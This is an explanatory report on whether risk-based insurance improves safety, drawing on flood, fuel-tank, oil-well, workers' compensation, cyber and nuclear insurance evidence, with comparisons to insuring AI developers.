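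Policyholders receive the discount, but the town pays for the work that earns it. If a town has 1,000 policies at an average of $1,000, a 10 percent discount saves its residents $100,000 a year, and the town government receives none of it. Officials gain only if residents notice the saving and give them credit. Policyholders as a whole also save nothing. Woodwell Climate's *The insurance industry isn't built to keep up with rising floods* explains that the NFIP raises premiums across the state to make up for the discounts, so towns that earn few points help pay for those that earn many.

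The system's effect on flood damage is hard to judge. Towns earn points for activities such as publishing a map, which prevents damage only if someone acts on it. GAO criticised FEMA for not having checked some of these activities, which is a concern because towns will probably choose the cheapest ways to earn points. Towns that join are also likely to be better organised or more worried about floods than those that don't, so lower damage there would not prove that the discount reduced it.

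### Whether price adds anything to a rule

Florida's flood plains had elevation rules both before and after Risk Rating 2.0. Fabian's evidence that higher premiums reduced building there is imprecise, but it suggests that price can affect whether someone builds even when a rule already controls how they build. None of this evidence shows that higher premiums made developers build above the required height.

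Price can also correct a rule that treats very different places alike. Ostriker and Russo estimate that Florida's rules achieve about the right total reduction in damage but at best a tenth of the possible net benefit. Elevation costs more than the damage it prevents in the safer parts of the flood zone, and developers still build too much in the most dangerous parts. A tax equal to each house's expected flood damage would avoid both errors, and they estimate the gain at more than $2,700 per new house.

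An accurate premium would work like that tax only if everyone had to pay it, but about half of homeowners in the flood zone have a policy, compared with 2 percent outside it. The tax also requires a good estimate of each house's risk. A fixed height requirement needs less information and applies to uninsured houses too, so it is more dependable when the insurer's estimates are poor.

People can also weaken a rule by changing where it applies. Ostriker and Russo (2025) found in *The Shape of Regulation* that Florida's flood zones became more irregular between about 1980 and 2017, especially where there was more development. This is consistent with owners petitioning FEMA to remove their land from the zone, either to correct an error or because they have raised the ground. But in Miami-Dade County, Ostriker and Russo found no link between these changes and higher ground. They infer that the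 potential premium savings were too small to make many owners raise their land, and that most of the flood zones' effect came from building codes. The evidence is correlational, and some of the changes may have corrected bad maps.

### How insurance helped to spread the rules

Flood insurance may have done more for safety by getting towns to adopt building rules than by charging accurate prices. Towns must adopt the elevation standard to join the NFIP, and FEMA can suspend a town that stops enforcing it. Residents then lose access to NFIP insurance and will have trouble getting a federally backed mortgage on the flood plain.

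Peralta and Scott describe two main reasons for towns to join once their detailed maps arrived: higher coverage limits and the threat of losing federal disaster aid. Because these came together, nobody can say how many towns would have adopted the rules for the insurance alone, but cheap insurance made the offer more attractive. The subsidies that weakened the price signal may therefore have helped spread a rule that cuts claims by about 30 percent, while also encouraging people to stay in places that flood.

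Accurate pricing could weaken this arrangement, because a town has less to lose from suspension as premiums rise and residents drop their policies. The town would still risk losing disaster aid, but the government can make that threat without an insurer.

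## Businesses required to insure against the harm they cause

Homeowners who neglect flood protection mostly risk their own property, but an AI developer that neglects safety puts other people at risk, as does a gas station whose buried tanks leak into the drinking water. American law requires many businesses that could harm others to carry insurance or a similar guarantee. Reforms covering fuel tanks in Michigan and oil wells in Texas show how such businesses respond when the price of this coverage starts to depend on their risk. Many of them are judgment-proof, meaning they couldn't pay for all the harm they might cause, so in theory risk-based pricing should improve their safety more than it improves a homeowner's.

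These businesses resemble AI developers only in part. There are thousands of gas stations and small oil producers, and engineers have long known why steel tanks rust and how wells pollute water. Michigan had well over a thousand fuel leaks a year in the early 1990s, enough for insurers to learn which tanks leak most. Only a few companies train frontier AI models, their technology changes quickly, and the catastrophes that most worry policymakers have not happened. A fuel-tank policy also covers at least $1 million per leak, well above the average clean-up cost of about $125,000. The two reforms therefore show what risk-based liability insurance can achieve when insurers understand the hazard and the policy covers most of the harm.

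### How Michigan came to price fuel tanks by risk

In 1988 the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) required owners of underground fuel tanks to prove they could pay for leaks. They could buy private insurance or join a state fund that offered similar cover. Private insurance was scarce and expensive, so many states set up funds. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana created almost identical ones in 1988 or 1989.

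The funds typically charged about $100 a year per tank, whatever its age, material or history of leaks, so installing a better tank did not lower the owner's fee. A fuel tax paid most of the cost. Members were supposed to meet federal technical standards, but states sometimes paid for leaks at stations that had violated those standards. An EPA official explained that owners and legislators saw the money as an entitlement, and that cleaning up the pollution mattered more than punishing the owner.

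By the mid-1990s, claims had made the Michigan and Illinois funds insolvent. Illinois raised its fuel tax and kept its fund, but Michigan closed its fund to new claims, and from July 1995 every tank owner in the state needed private cover. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used this difference to test whether risk-based pricing prevents leaks. The table shows the annual price per tank that one large insurer charged in 2004 for $1 million of cover.

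| Age of tank | Single-walled | Double-walled |
|---|---|---|
| 0–5 years | $284–339 | $185–221 |
| 16–20 years | $760–1,030 | $365–426 |
| 26–30 years | $1,450–1,690 | $441–509 |
| Over 35 years | $1,850 | $620 |

These savings were large enough to pay for safer equipment, whereas most flood insurance discounts don't cover the cost of raising a house. A double-walled tank cost about $2,600 to $3,000 more than a single-walled one, but it saved its owner more than $5,300 in premiums over 30 years, with future savings discounted at 5 percent a year.

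The prices also gave owners a reason to replace old tanks sooner. A station with three single-walled tanks, each 25 years old, could save about $3,300 in a year by replacing them. Postponing a $100,000 replacement by a year was worth only about $2,700, so the owner was better off replacing the tanks immediately, whereas under the state fund the owner was better off waiting.

Insurers could also refuse cover. In 1997, one insurer would not cover a system of three bare-steel tanks from 1975 with no protection against corrosion, and two others quoted $3,800 and $5,610 a year. All three quoted between $825 and $1,350 a year for a new fibreglass system.

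### How far leaks fell

Yin and colleagues collected records of about 236,000 tanks and every reported leak in the three states from 1990 to 2003. The records cover gas stations and other sites with fuel tanks, such as airports and car dealerships. The table gives the average yearly number of sites with a leak per 100 sites, including closed sites. It leaves out 1995, when Michigan changed systems midyear.

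| State | 1990–94 | 1996–2003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | 61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | 46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | 49% |

Leaks became less common everywhere, partly because federal rules required better leak detection by 1993 and protection against corrosion by 1998. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 sites than Illinois's, a difference equal to 23 percent of Michigan's original rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that the reform prevented about 3,200 leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in clean-up costs.

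Those totals depend on how Michigan's leaks would have changed without the reform. Michigan began with older tanks and more leaks, so it had more room to improve. If its leak rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's without the reform, it would have reached 3.51 instead of 2.56. On that assumption, the reform still cut leaks by 27 percent, but it prevented only about 2,000 leaks and saved about $250 million.

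Only Michigan changed its system, so it is hard to rule out other causes. The study's margins of error account for mistakes in the records but not for another event that affected only Michigan. Owners might also have hurried to find and report old leaks while the state fund would still pay, which would have raised Michigan's earlier rate and lowered its later one. Leaving out 1995 removes only part of any such rush, because the legislature voted in 1994 to close the fund and some owners may have acted then. Yin and colleagues found that no single year explains the result. Michigan's rate was higher than Illinois's every year until 1995 and lower in most years afterwards.

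Nine other states had closed their funds to new claims by 2007, and Yin and colleagues called for studies of those states to check their finding.

### Better tanks or closed stations

About two-thirds of the sites in all three states closed during the period, and the loss of old stations could itself have reduced leaks. But the share of sites still operating fell by almost the same amount in Michigan (56 percentage points) and Illinois (57 points). Private insurance added perhaps $1,000 to $3,000 a year to a typical station's costs, too little to close many stations that met the federal standards.

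The clearest evidence of greater care comes from sites that stayed open throughout, because closures cannot explain changes in their leak rate. That rate fell from 8.08 to 3.51 per 100 in Michigan and from 6.27 to 3.72 in Illinois. Michigan's final rate was again about 27 percent lower than if it had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's.

Changes to the tanks support the same explanation, although nobody systematically recorded what owners spent on prevention. The average number of tanks at Michigan's continuing sites fell from 3.6 to 3.1, while the average in Illinois barely changed. The average number of tanks more than 20 years old stayed at 1.0 per site in Michigan but rose from 0.5 to 0.7 in Illinois. Michigan's owners therefore seem to have done more than Illinois's to replace or remove ageing tanks.

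Some of this work may have happened anyway, only later. Many sites in Illinois closed abruptly in 1999, after the exemption for older tanks ended. Michigan had no similar wave of closures, which suggests that tank owners there had already upgraded or closed most of their substandard tanks.

Yin and colleagues attribute about half of Michigan's greater improvement relative to Illinois to sites that stayed open and half to sites that closed. The same share of sites closed in both states, but those that closed in Michigan leaked more. It is less certain that insurance caused the half due to closures, because the Michigan sites that eventually closed were already leaking 1.7 times as often as those in Illinois before the reform, compared with 1.8 times afterwards. In the comparison with Indiana, which has poorer records, closures account for a larger share of Michigan's greater improvement.

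Owners could also have reported fewer leaks to protect their premiums. One insurer raised premiums by 10 to 20 percent after a leak, but this was small compared with the $125,000 clean-up bill, which the insurer would pay only if the owner reported the leak. Owners who hid a leak risked a federal fine of $11,000 a day and the loss of their cover. Inspectors visited 30 to 40 percent of Michigan's sites each year, and buyers usually tested the soil before purchasing a station. Concealment therefore probably doesn't explain most of the fall, though there are no good figures on how many leaks owners hid.

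### Why fines and safety rules were not enough

Owners of fuel tanks already faced safety rules and penalties before Michigan changed its insurance system. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail*, explain why these had limited effect on small firms. Fines do little to deter owners who have too few assets to pay them and can declare bankruptcy. Maintenance rules work only if someone checks, and regulators had too few staff to monitor every station.

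Compulsory insurance makes the regulator's job easier. An official only has to confirm that a gas station has a valid policy, and the insurer has a reason to check the tanks because it will pay for any leak. This works only if the insurer can assess the risk cheaply. A tank's age and material are easy to verify, and they predict leaks well.

Besides changing how insurance was priced, the Michigan reform replaced a lenient public fund with companies that could refuse cover, raised the average cost of insurance and rewarded owners for using approved maintenance services. The study measures the combined effect of these changes, so it cannot show how much of the improvement came from the pricing alone.

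### Bonds for Texas oil and gas wells

Texas used a different kind of guarantee, the surety bond, in which an insurer promises to pay the state, up to a set amount, if a company fails to clean up after itself. The insurer then tries to recover the money from the company, so it loses money only if the company can't repay it. A solvent company therefore still bears the full cost of its carelessness, whereas ordinary liability insurance would cover some of that cost.

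Texas was mainly concerned about orphan wells, which operators abandon without plugging and which can pollute groundwater. Many operators would have struggled to pay for a serious accident. About four-fifths had annual revenue of less than roughly $1 million, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*. From 1991, Texas required bonds from some producers, but those with a good record could pay $100 a year instead, and most did. A law passed in June 2001 extended the bond requirement to all producers.

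Boomhower's 2015 dissertation, *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets*, describes bond prices. A producer could cover up to ten wells with one $25,000 bond. At a typical rate of 2 percent, the bond cost $500 a year. A producer with weak finances or a poor safety record might pay 15 percent, or $3,750, and have to put up collateral.

Each producer had to comply when it next renewed its annual licence, starting in March 2002. The state regulator had assigned the renewal months long before, so producers could not choose when the rule would apply to them. Boomhower compared firms whose renewals fell shortly before the start date with those whose renewals fell shortly after. Normally, about 10 percent of firms left the industry at renewal. The rule increased this by 5 to 7 percentage points, and a comparison with producers in Louisiana gave a similar result. The table shows the share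 of firms of each size that left in each March-to-February year. It covers only firms already producing before 1997.

| Size of firm, by output | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Third fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Small firms accounted for almost all the extra departures. In every size group, fewer firms left in 2003 than in 2001, so the rule may have caused some firms that would have left soon anyway to leave earlier.

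The firms that left also had worse records. In the dissertation's data, they had 42 percent more rule violations per well than the firms that stayed. About 22 percent of them faced plugging costs of more than twice their annual revenue, compared with 9.5 percent of those that stayed. These figures include firms that would have left without the rule. Some careful producers may also have left because they could not provide collateral, the problem Shavell identified with requiring people to insure more than they can afford.

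### What happened to pollution

Departing firms left about 16 orphan wells a month before the rule and about 3 a month afterwards. Adjusted for the number of leases each firm operated (a lease is a piece of land on which a firm has the right to drill), the rate fell by 65 percent. Violations of water-protection rules fell by 25 percent overall and by 33 percent among the smallest four-fifths of firms. Large drillers' violations hardly changed, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). One would expect this if the bonds mainly affected firms that could not otherwise pay for the harm they caused.

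Blowouts, in which oil or gas escapes uncontrollably from a well, fell by 69 percent relative to the number of active drilling rigs. A comparison with Louisiana reduces the estimate to 51 percent and makes it much less precise. In Boomhower's dissertation, the smallest producers, which together supplied a fifth of the state's oil and gas, had about 40 percent of its blowouts. Even if all of those had stopped, the total would have fallen by only about 40 percent, less than either estimate, so larger firms must also have become safer, or something besides the bonds must have contributed.

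The evidence about pollution is weaker than the evidence about which firms left. Boomhower compares violations and blowouts before and after June 2001, when the law passed, rather than before and after each firm's renewal date. Producers had some reason to improve early, because a better record could get them a cheaper bond. But the blowout rate dropped months before anyone had to buy a bond, so another change in the industry could have caused part of the drop. Boomhower found no other new Texas rule that seemed likely to explain the drop.

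Much of the improvement seems to have come from firms that stayed in business. In the dissertation, violations per well fell by 16 percent among those firms and by 19 percent when departing firms are included. For blowouts, the declines were 62 and 67 percent. It is uncertain exactly how much of the improvement came from firms taking more care and how much from firms leaving, because the estimates for violations are imprecise and the published study revised some of the dissertation's other figures.

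Care and exit can't be cleanly separated for orphan wells, because only a firm that leaves the industry can orphan a well. The improvement came from firms leaving more responsibly, by plugging their wells or selling them. Other operators took over about 88 percent of the leases held by firms that left in 2002. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) found that most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Unlike a gas station's tanks, which are removed when the station closes, an oil producer's wells may pass to a buyer along with their risk. Exit therefore improved safety in Texas partly because the new owners were more careful.

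Changes in reporting could explain some of the fall in blowouts, since operators report these themselves. They are less likely to explain the fall in orphan wells, because a firm cannot easily hide an abandoned well from a regulator that knows where the well is and who last held the licence.

### How firms pass on harm they should pay for

Firms can also escape liability by selling dangerous assets to a buyer that cannot pay for the damage. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman studied this in the American oil and gas industry in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*. According to NBER's summary, *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (2026), they followed hundreds of thousands of wells in Texas and three other states from 1992 to 2023. About 8 percent of wells changed hands each year, and low-earning wells often went to smaller firms. Five years after a transfer, wells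 that had stopped producing were 5 percentage points less likely to be plugged than wells that had not changed hands.

Firms may have made these transfers for reasons other than escaping clean-up costs. A small firm with low overheads may be able to run an old well profitably, and wells sold to small firms were more likely to stay in production. But this does not easily explain why transferred wells that had stopped producing remained unplugged.

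Bonds discourage this practice only if they are large enough. Under the 2002 rules, a Texas producer could cover 99 wells with a $50,000 bond, or about $505 per well. Plugging a typical well now costs $20,000 to $180,000. A producer that could not pay the difference would have little financial reason to plug its wells, even if the insurer priced the bond perfectly. According to the University of Michigan's Ford School, state bond requirements are often too low to get companies to plug their wells.

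Large companies can be judgment-proof too. *Too Liable To Regulate* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2026) describes Diversified Energy, which has about 68,000 wells and a stock-market value of $1.14 billion. Even at $20,000 each, plugging them all would cost $1.36 billion. The company is not necessarily insolvent, since most of that cost may be years away, but the example shows that a company's size is a poor guide to whether it can pay for the harm it might cause. An AI developer worth hundreds of billions of dollars could also be unable to pay for a large enough catastrophe.

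The Harvard article adds that regulators may enforce the rules less strictly against such companies, because a large bill could push them into liquidation and leave taxpayers to pay for the clean-up. Compulsory insurance could reduce this problem by making the money available in advance, but only up to the policy limit.

### When premiums depend on past claims

Insurers can estimate a firm's risk from its equipment, as they did for fuel tanks, or from its past claims, a method called experience rating. Experience rating is widely used in workers' compensation insurance, which pays for injuries at work. Most American employers must have this insurance, and for all but the smallest, the premium depends partly on how their claims compare with those of similar businesses.

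Experience rating is useful when an insurer cannot judge safety directly. Inspecting every factory's training and supervision would be expensive, but a firm that trains its workers badly will probably have more injuries, which will eventually raise its premium. The firm can also choose whatever precautions work best, including ones the insurer has not thought of.

As with FEMA's surcharge for repeated flood claims, the drawback is that employers can reduce claims without preventing injuries. Suppose an injury would raise a firm's premiums by a total of $12,000 over the next few years. The firm could prevent the injury by spending $5,000 on a guard for the machine. But it could also avoid the increase after an injury by pressing the worker not to file a claim, or by quietly paying a small medical bill itself.

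Researchers have long suspected that some employers suppress claims in this way. Doing so is probably easier than hiding a fuel leak, because workers who fear losing their jobs may stay silent and a strained back leaves no contaminated soil for a buyer or an inspector to find. An employer can also hire a contractor for its most dangerous work so that the injuries appear on the contractor's record, much as an oil company can sell its worst wells.

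A fall in workers' compensation claims is therefore weak evidence of greater care. Researchers can look at deaths instead, which are much harder to hide. If experience rating reduced claims for minor injuries but not deaths, a plausible explanation would be that firms were suppressing claims, but they may also have taken precautions that prevent strained backs and do little to prevent fatal accidents. Deaths are also too rare at any one firm to be a good measure of its safety from year to year.

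The same problem could arise with AI. A developer may be the only party that knows one of its models behaved dangerously during testing. If reporting the incident raised the premium and concealing it carried little risk, experience rating would reward concealment. Fuel-tank owners had better reasons to report leaks, because the insurer paid for the clean-up and others were likely to discover the leaks eventually.

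## Insurers as safety supervisors: the records of cyber and nuclear insurance

An insurer can make its customers safer without changing their premiums. It can inspect a factory, refuse to cover an old boiler or require sprinklers before it sells a policy. Legal scholars have argued for more than a decade about whether insurers do this well enough to replace some government regulation. Sceptics point to cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking, and optimists point to nuclear power plant insurance.

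### The argument for insurers as regulators

*Outsourcing Regulation* (Ben-Shahar and Logue, 2012) argues that insurers sometimes regulate safety better than governments do. A government inspector earns nothing extra for preventing an accident, but an insurer that has already collected the premium saves money on every claim it prevents. Insurers also see claims from many customers, so they can learn which precautions work. Competition should make them use that knowledge. If a $200 precaution prevents $500 of claims, an insurer can require it, cut the premium by more than $200, and win customers from its rivals.

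The table gives examples of tools insurers have besides price. The examples come from Trout and from the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, a condensed version of Ben-Shahar and Logue's article.

| Tool | Example |
|---|---|
| Deductibles | The policyholder pays the first part of each loss |
| Inspection | Pollution insurers send engineers to see how a landfill disposes of waste |
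| Advice | Workers' compensation insurers help employers reorganise workplaces and train staff |
| Conditions and refusals | Cyber insurers require stronger log-in security before they sell a policy |
| Research | Car insurers run an institute that crash-tests cars |
| Lobbying | Car insurers campaigned for compulsory airbags |
| Checks after a claim | An insurer cancels the policy of a customer who gave false answers when applying |

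Insurers can also encourage precautions that benefit people other than the buyer. A hidden tracking device helps the police recover a stolen car, and it also deters theft of other cars, because thieves can't tell which cars have one. Owners buy too few trackers because strangers get part of the benefit. An insurer that covers many cars in the area gains from the general fall in theft, which helps explain why car insurers often take 20 percent off the premium for a tracker.

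Ben-Shahar and Logue expect liability insurers to be especially good at regulating product safety. A health insurer rarely knows which ladder its customer owns, but the ladder manufacturer's liability insurer can examine the design and the factory's quality controls.

### The argument against

Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that this view is too optimistic. They argue that insurers mostly limit the carelessness that insurance itself creates. Suppose a company would have 10 accidents a year without insurance and 14 with it, because being insured makes it less careful. If the insurer's inspections cut that to 12, the company still has two more accidents than it would have without insurance.

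*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) describes several obstacles to insurers supervising safety. Inspections are expensive. Rivals can copy an insurer's safety research without paying for it, and customers may resent intrusive rules. An insurer that gives safety advice may also be sued over it.

Insurers also want to reduce claims, which does not always reduce harm. A company can lower its liability by destroying records of its negligence, and its insurer benefits too. Trout cites a study of insurance against discrimination claims by employees that found insurers mainly taught employers how to avoid lawsuits. Another study found that insurers covering company directors often did little to prevent misconduct.

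Insurers seem to be better at improving safety when they can cheaply measure how careful their customers are. Trout cites a study of American drivers who let their insurers monitor their driving in return for a possible discount. These drivers were already safer than average, and they became 30 percent safer once the monitoring began. The insurers could measure driving directly, much as Michigan's insurers could check the age and material of a fuel tank.

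Insurers also have more reason to supervise policyholders with large policies. Insurance professionals told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of insurers' attention. A $50,000 inspection makes little sense for a $1 million policy but is a minor expense for one that could cost the insurer $500 million. Most cyber policies have small limits or exclude catastrophes, while a nuclear liability policy covers $500 million.

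### What officials hoped cyber insurance would do

Cyber insurance grew out of a 2002 California law that required companies to tell residents when someone had stolen their personal data. Customers began to sue, and companies wanted insurance against the cost. A 2015 Ponemon Institute study found that a company with a data breach spent an average of $1.07 million on legal costs, $990,000 on detecting and investigating the breach, and $170,000 on notifying people. Insurers later extended their policies to other losses, including losses from ransomware attacks, in which attackers lock a company's files and demand money to release them.

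In October 2012, the Department of Homeland Security gathered experts in Washington to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. According to *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025), the reasoning was that insurers would learn from claims which safeguards stopped attacks and offer discounts to companies that used them. Insurers could also update their requirements every year when policies renewed, while a government agency might take many years to write a single rule.

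The market did grow, but Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that it did little to improve security.

### Why premiums did not reward good security

Cyber insurers rely mainly on long questionnaires that cover, for example, whether a company encrypts its data and uses multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A company can honestly answer yes and still be easy to attack, perhaps because some old accounts still require only a password.

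Insurers learn so little from the answers that most set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. A company with better security therefore gets little or no discount.

Insurers might have learned to price security better if they had had good records of past attacks. But companies did not have to report most kinds of attack, and many kept quiet to protect their reputations and avoid lawsuits. Even complete records would have gone out of date quickly, because attackers change their methods when their targets improve their defences. Past claims are a much better guide to future leaks from steel fuel tanks, because the tanks rust in much the same way from one decade to the next.

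Competition made cyber insurers less thorough, contrary to Ben-Shahar and Logue's theory. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) explain in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* that brokers and customers press insurers to keep their assessments quick and unobtrusive. An insurer that insists on testing a customer's network may lose that customer to a rival that requires only a form. Thorough testing could pay for itself if it let the insurer offer safer companies a much lower price, but the insurer would need to know which safeguards work.

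After a cyberattack, an insurer often provides lawyers to oversee the investigation. Some of these lawyers don't want investigators to record which safeguards were missing, because customers who sue the attacked company might obtain the report. Omitting these details can reduce the cost of the current claim, but it also deprives the insurer of information it could use to prevent future ones.

Because many companies depend on the same software and cloud services, one attack exploiting a flaw in Windows could lead to claims from a large share of an insurer's customers at once. Many insurers responded by limiting how much cover they sold and excluding some catastrophes, such as attacks sponsored by foreign governments. Insurers don't pay claims for excluded attacks, so they can't reduce what they pay out by helping customers prevent them.

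The CSIS article *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* similarly observes that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and never developed a reliable way to verify customers' security. In 2022, a decade after the Washington meeting, the federal government passed a law to itself collect reports of attacks on critical infrastructure.

### Whether stricter conditions improved security

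A wave of ransomware claims in 2019 and 2020 took insurers by surprise. They doubled or tripled the premiums of many customers and became stricter about whom they would insure. Many insurers now require encryption, firewalls and multi-factor authentication.

Such a condition can improve security even if it doesn't affect the premium, because a company that fails to meet it may not get insurance. Tech Policy Press's *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication standard. Insurers probably helped, but the attacks also gave companies a reason to adopt it, so it is hard to say how much of the change insurance caused.

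Conditions of coverage also have limits. They give a company no reason to do more than the insurer requires, and Schwarcz and Wolff say that insurers often lack good evidence about which safeguards work best. Insurers also tend to accept applicants' answers without checking them closely until there is a claim. Ben-Shahar and Logue defend this practice because it is much cheaper than investigating every applicant and still punishes lying. But a company that honestly overlooked a few old accounts could learn of its mistake only after an attack, when its insurer disputes the claim.

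Trout notes that cyber insurance has mostly been profitable, which suggests that insurers price the risk reasonably well overall. The usual measure of profitability is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that goes to pay claims. In 2017, the WannaCry and NotPetya attacks caused insured losses of about $60 million and $3 billion respectively, but the industry's loss ratio that year was only 32.4 percent. The ratio rose sharply in 2020 and 2021 and then returned to its earlier level. Trout attributes the rise to the pandemic, which moved many employees onto poorly protected home networks, but the pandemic can't explain the ransomware claims that Schwarcz and Wolff date to 2019.

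Insurers' profits are a poor measure of their customers' security. An insurer that pays $60 in claims for every $100 in premiums can halve its loss ratio by doubling its prices, without preventing any attacks. Excluding the worst attacks from coverage also lowers the ratio. Trout acknowledges that the industry's overall results are weak evidence of whether insurers price each company's risk accurately.

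Insurance could encourage some attacks, because criminals have more reason to target insured companies if they expect those companies to pay ransoms more readily. Kidnap insurance creates the same danger, though Trout notes that kidnap insurers have worked hard to reduce it.

Neither Schwarcz and Wolff's criticism nor Trout's defence rests on a comparison of attacks on similar companies with and without cyber insurance. Simply comparing insured and uninsured companies would be misleading, because cautious companies may be more likely to buy insurance and insurers may turn away the worst-protected ones. Researchers could instead compare companies that renewed their policies just before an insurer introduced a new requirement with companies that renewed just after, much as Boomhower did with the Texas bond rule. They would need a record of attacks that did not depend on companies filing claims.

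Schwarcz and Wolff therefore make a strong case that cyber premiums have not rewarded good security. Their broader conclusion, that insurance has done little for security, is less certain, because policy conditions may have improved security even if prices did not.

### How nuclear accident insurance works

In the early years of nuclear power, American electricity companies were reluctant to build reactors because they couldn't get affordable insurance against a major accident. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which some writers now treat as a model for AI. The Act makes reactor owners pay all the damages that courts award to the public for nuclear accidents, up to a limit. After a severe release of radiation, owners must also give up most of their legal defences, so they have less to gain than a hacked company from hiding evidence of carelessness.

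The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the layers of money available for a nuclear accident. The table shows the amounts for an accident at one of the 95 large reactors in the system.

| Layer | Who pays | Most it can pay |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance policy for the site | A pool of private insurers | $500 million |
| Charges after the accident | The owners of all 95 reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | $15.0 billion |
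| Surcharge of 5 percent | The same owners, up to $7.9 million per reactor | $0.75 billion |
| Damage above about $16.3 billion | Congress decides | No set amount |

If an accident caused $2 billion of damage, the private insurers would pay the first $500 million. Reactor owners would split the remaining $1.5 billion, paying about $15.8 million per reactor. An owner can't be charged more than $24.7 million a year for each reactor, so the largest possible charge would take almost seven years to collect.

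Only the first layer has an ordinary yearly premium. In 2025, that premium averaged about $1.1 million for a site with one reactor, according to *Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, a fact sheet from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal safety regulator.

The charges in the second layer do not depend on how careful an owner has been. A company with one reactor would pay at most about $166 million, roughly 1 percent of the total available, whether the accident happened at its own plant or at any other in the country. The second layer therefore adds little to an owner's motive to make its own reactor safe, but it gives every owner a reason to worry about safety at the others.

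An accident can also destroy the owner's reactor, which is worth billions of dollars, along with the income from its electricity. Since the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, the NRC has required at least $1.06 billion of property insurance for each site, to pay for stabilising and cleaning up a damaged reactor. The only insurer that currently provides it is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual owned by the nuclear companies.

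### Inspections by insurers and by the industry

American Nuclear Insurers, the pool that provides the first layer of coverage, sends its own engineers into the plants. According to its *Engineering for Safety*, the engineers assess each plant's risk, help set its premium and recommend improvements. A plant that does badly can face a surcharge.

The pool has no competitors in nuclear liability insurance, so an owner can't escape a demanding inspection by changing insurers. Trout argues that this removes several obstacles that insurers face elsewhere. The pool can pay for research without a rival copying it, and it can give unwelcome advice without losing the customer. But an owner also can't switch insurers if the pool charges too much, although lawmakers could regulate its premiums.

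The nuclear industry also inspects itself through the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which it founded after Three Mile Island. Experienced staff from other plants take part in INPO's reviews, which are highly critical but private. According to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), the system works because the companies' chief executives are actively involved.

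NEIL adds to INPO's influence by requiring its members to belong to INPO. Members also have a financial stake in one another's safety. NEIL can charge each of them up to ten times its yearly premium after heavy losses, though it has never done so, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *AM Best Affirms Credit Ratings of Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited and Subsidiaries*.

According to Trout's 2024 paper, when one company ignored INPO's warnings, INPO took the unusual step of sharing them with the company's board and the NRC. The company's chief executive and chief operating officer lost their jobs.

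### Whether these inspections made reactors safer

No American nuclear accident has ever caused enough damage to the public to exhaust the first layer of insurance. The most expensive, Three Mile Island, cost the insurance pools about $71 million in claims and legal costs. This record is weak evidence that insurance improved safety, because major accidents are rare. If each reactor had a 1 in 10,000 chance of a major accident every year, a fleet of 95 reactors would have about a 65 percent chance of going 45 years without one.

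Researchers can learn more from smaller problems, which happen more often. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report prepared for the NRC, describes a programme that tracks events that could have led to reactor core damage. Over the ten years to 2020, six of the eight categories of such events became less common and the other two showed no trend. The report treats this as evidence that the NRC's own supervision works, but INPO or the insurers could also have brought about the improvement.

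Reactors have also become more reliable. They ran about 60 percent of the time in the year after Three Mile Island but more than 90 percent in the three years before 2010. Fewer breakdowns probably mean fewer dangerous situations. But a plant can also run more of the time because its owner refuels it faster, which doesn't necessarily make it safer.

Premiums seem to reflect safety. Trout reports that the insurance pool's ratings of individual plants are correlated with the NRC's reports and with a safety index that INPO usually keeps private. Gudgel (2023), in *Insurance and the public–private management of risk at US commercial nuclear power plants*, also presents evidence that premiums are related to measures of safety. But insurers may simply be charging less for plants that were already safe. The pool's ratings are also not fully independent of the NRC's and INPO's assessments, because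 its engineers stay in touch with both organizations to avoid repeating their work.

Nuclear insurers may also have judged the overall danger better than the government. A 1981 study calculated from premiums that insurers expected serious damage to a reactor's core about once in every 400 years of operation. A 1975 government report had put the figure at once in 20,000 years. Trout says a 1992 review of actual accidents found the insurers' estimate to be more accurate. Premiums also cover costs, profit and a margin for uncertainty, so the calculation may overstate the risk insurers expected. Still, the episode suggests insurers can assess a rare danger with few past claims, at least when they can study the technology in detail.

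The hardest problem is separating the effects of the insurers and INPO from those of the federal regulator, because the NRC tightened its own supervision over the same decades. In 1988 it asked every plant owner to look for weaknesses that could lead to a severe accident, and in 2000 it introduced a new inspection system. Every large American reactor has been subject to all of this supervision, so there is no group of similar reactors without private inspections for comparison. Yin and colleagues, by contrast, could compare Michigan's fuel tanks with those in states that kept their public funds.

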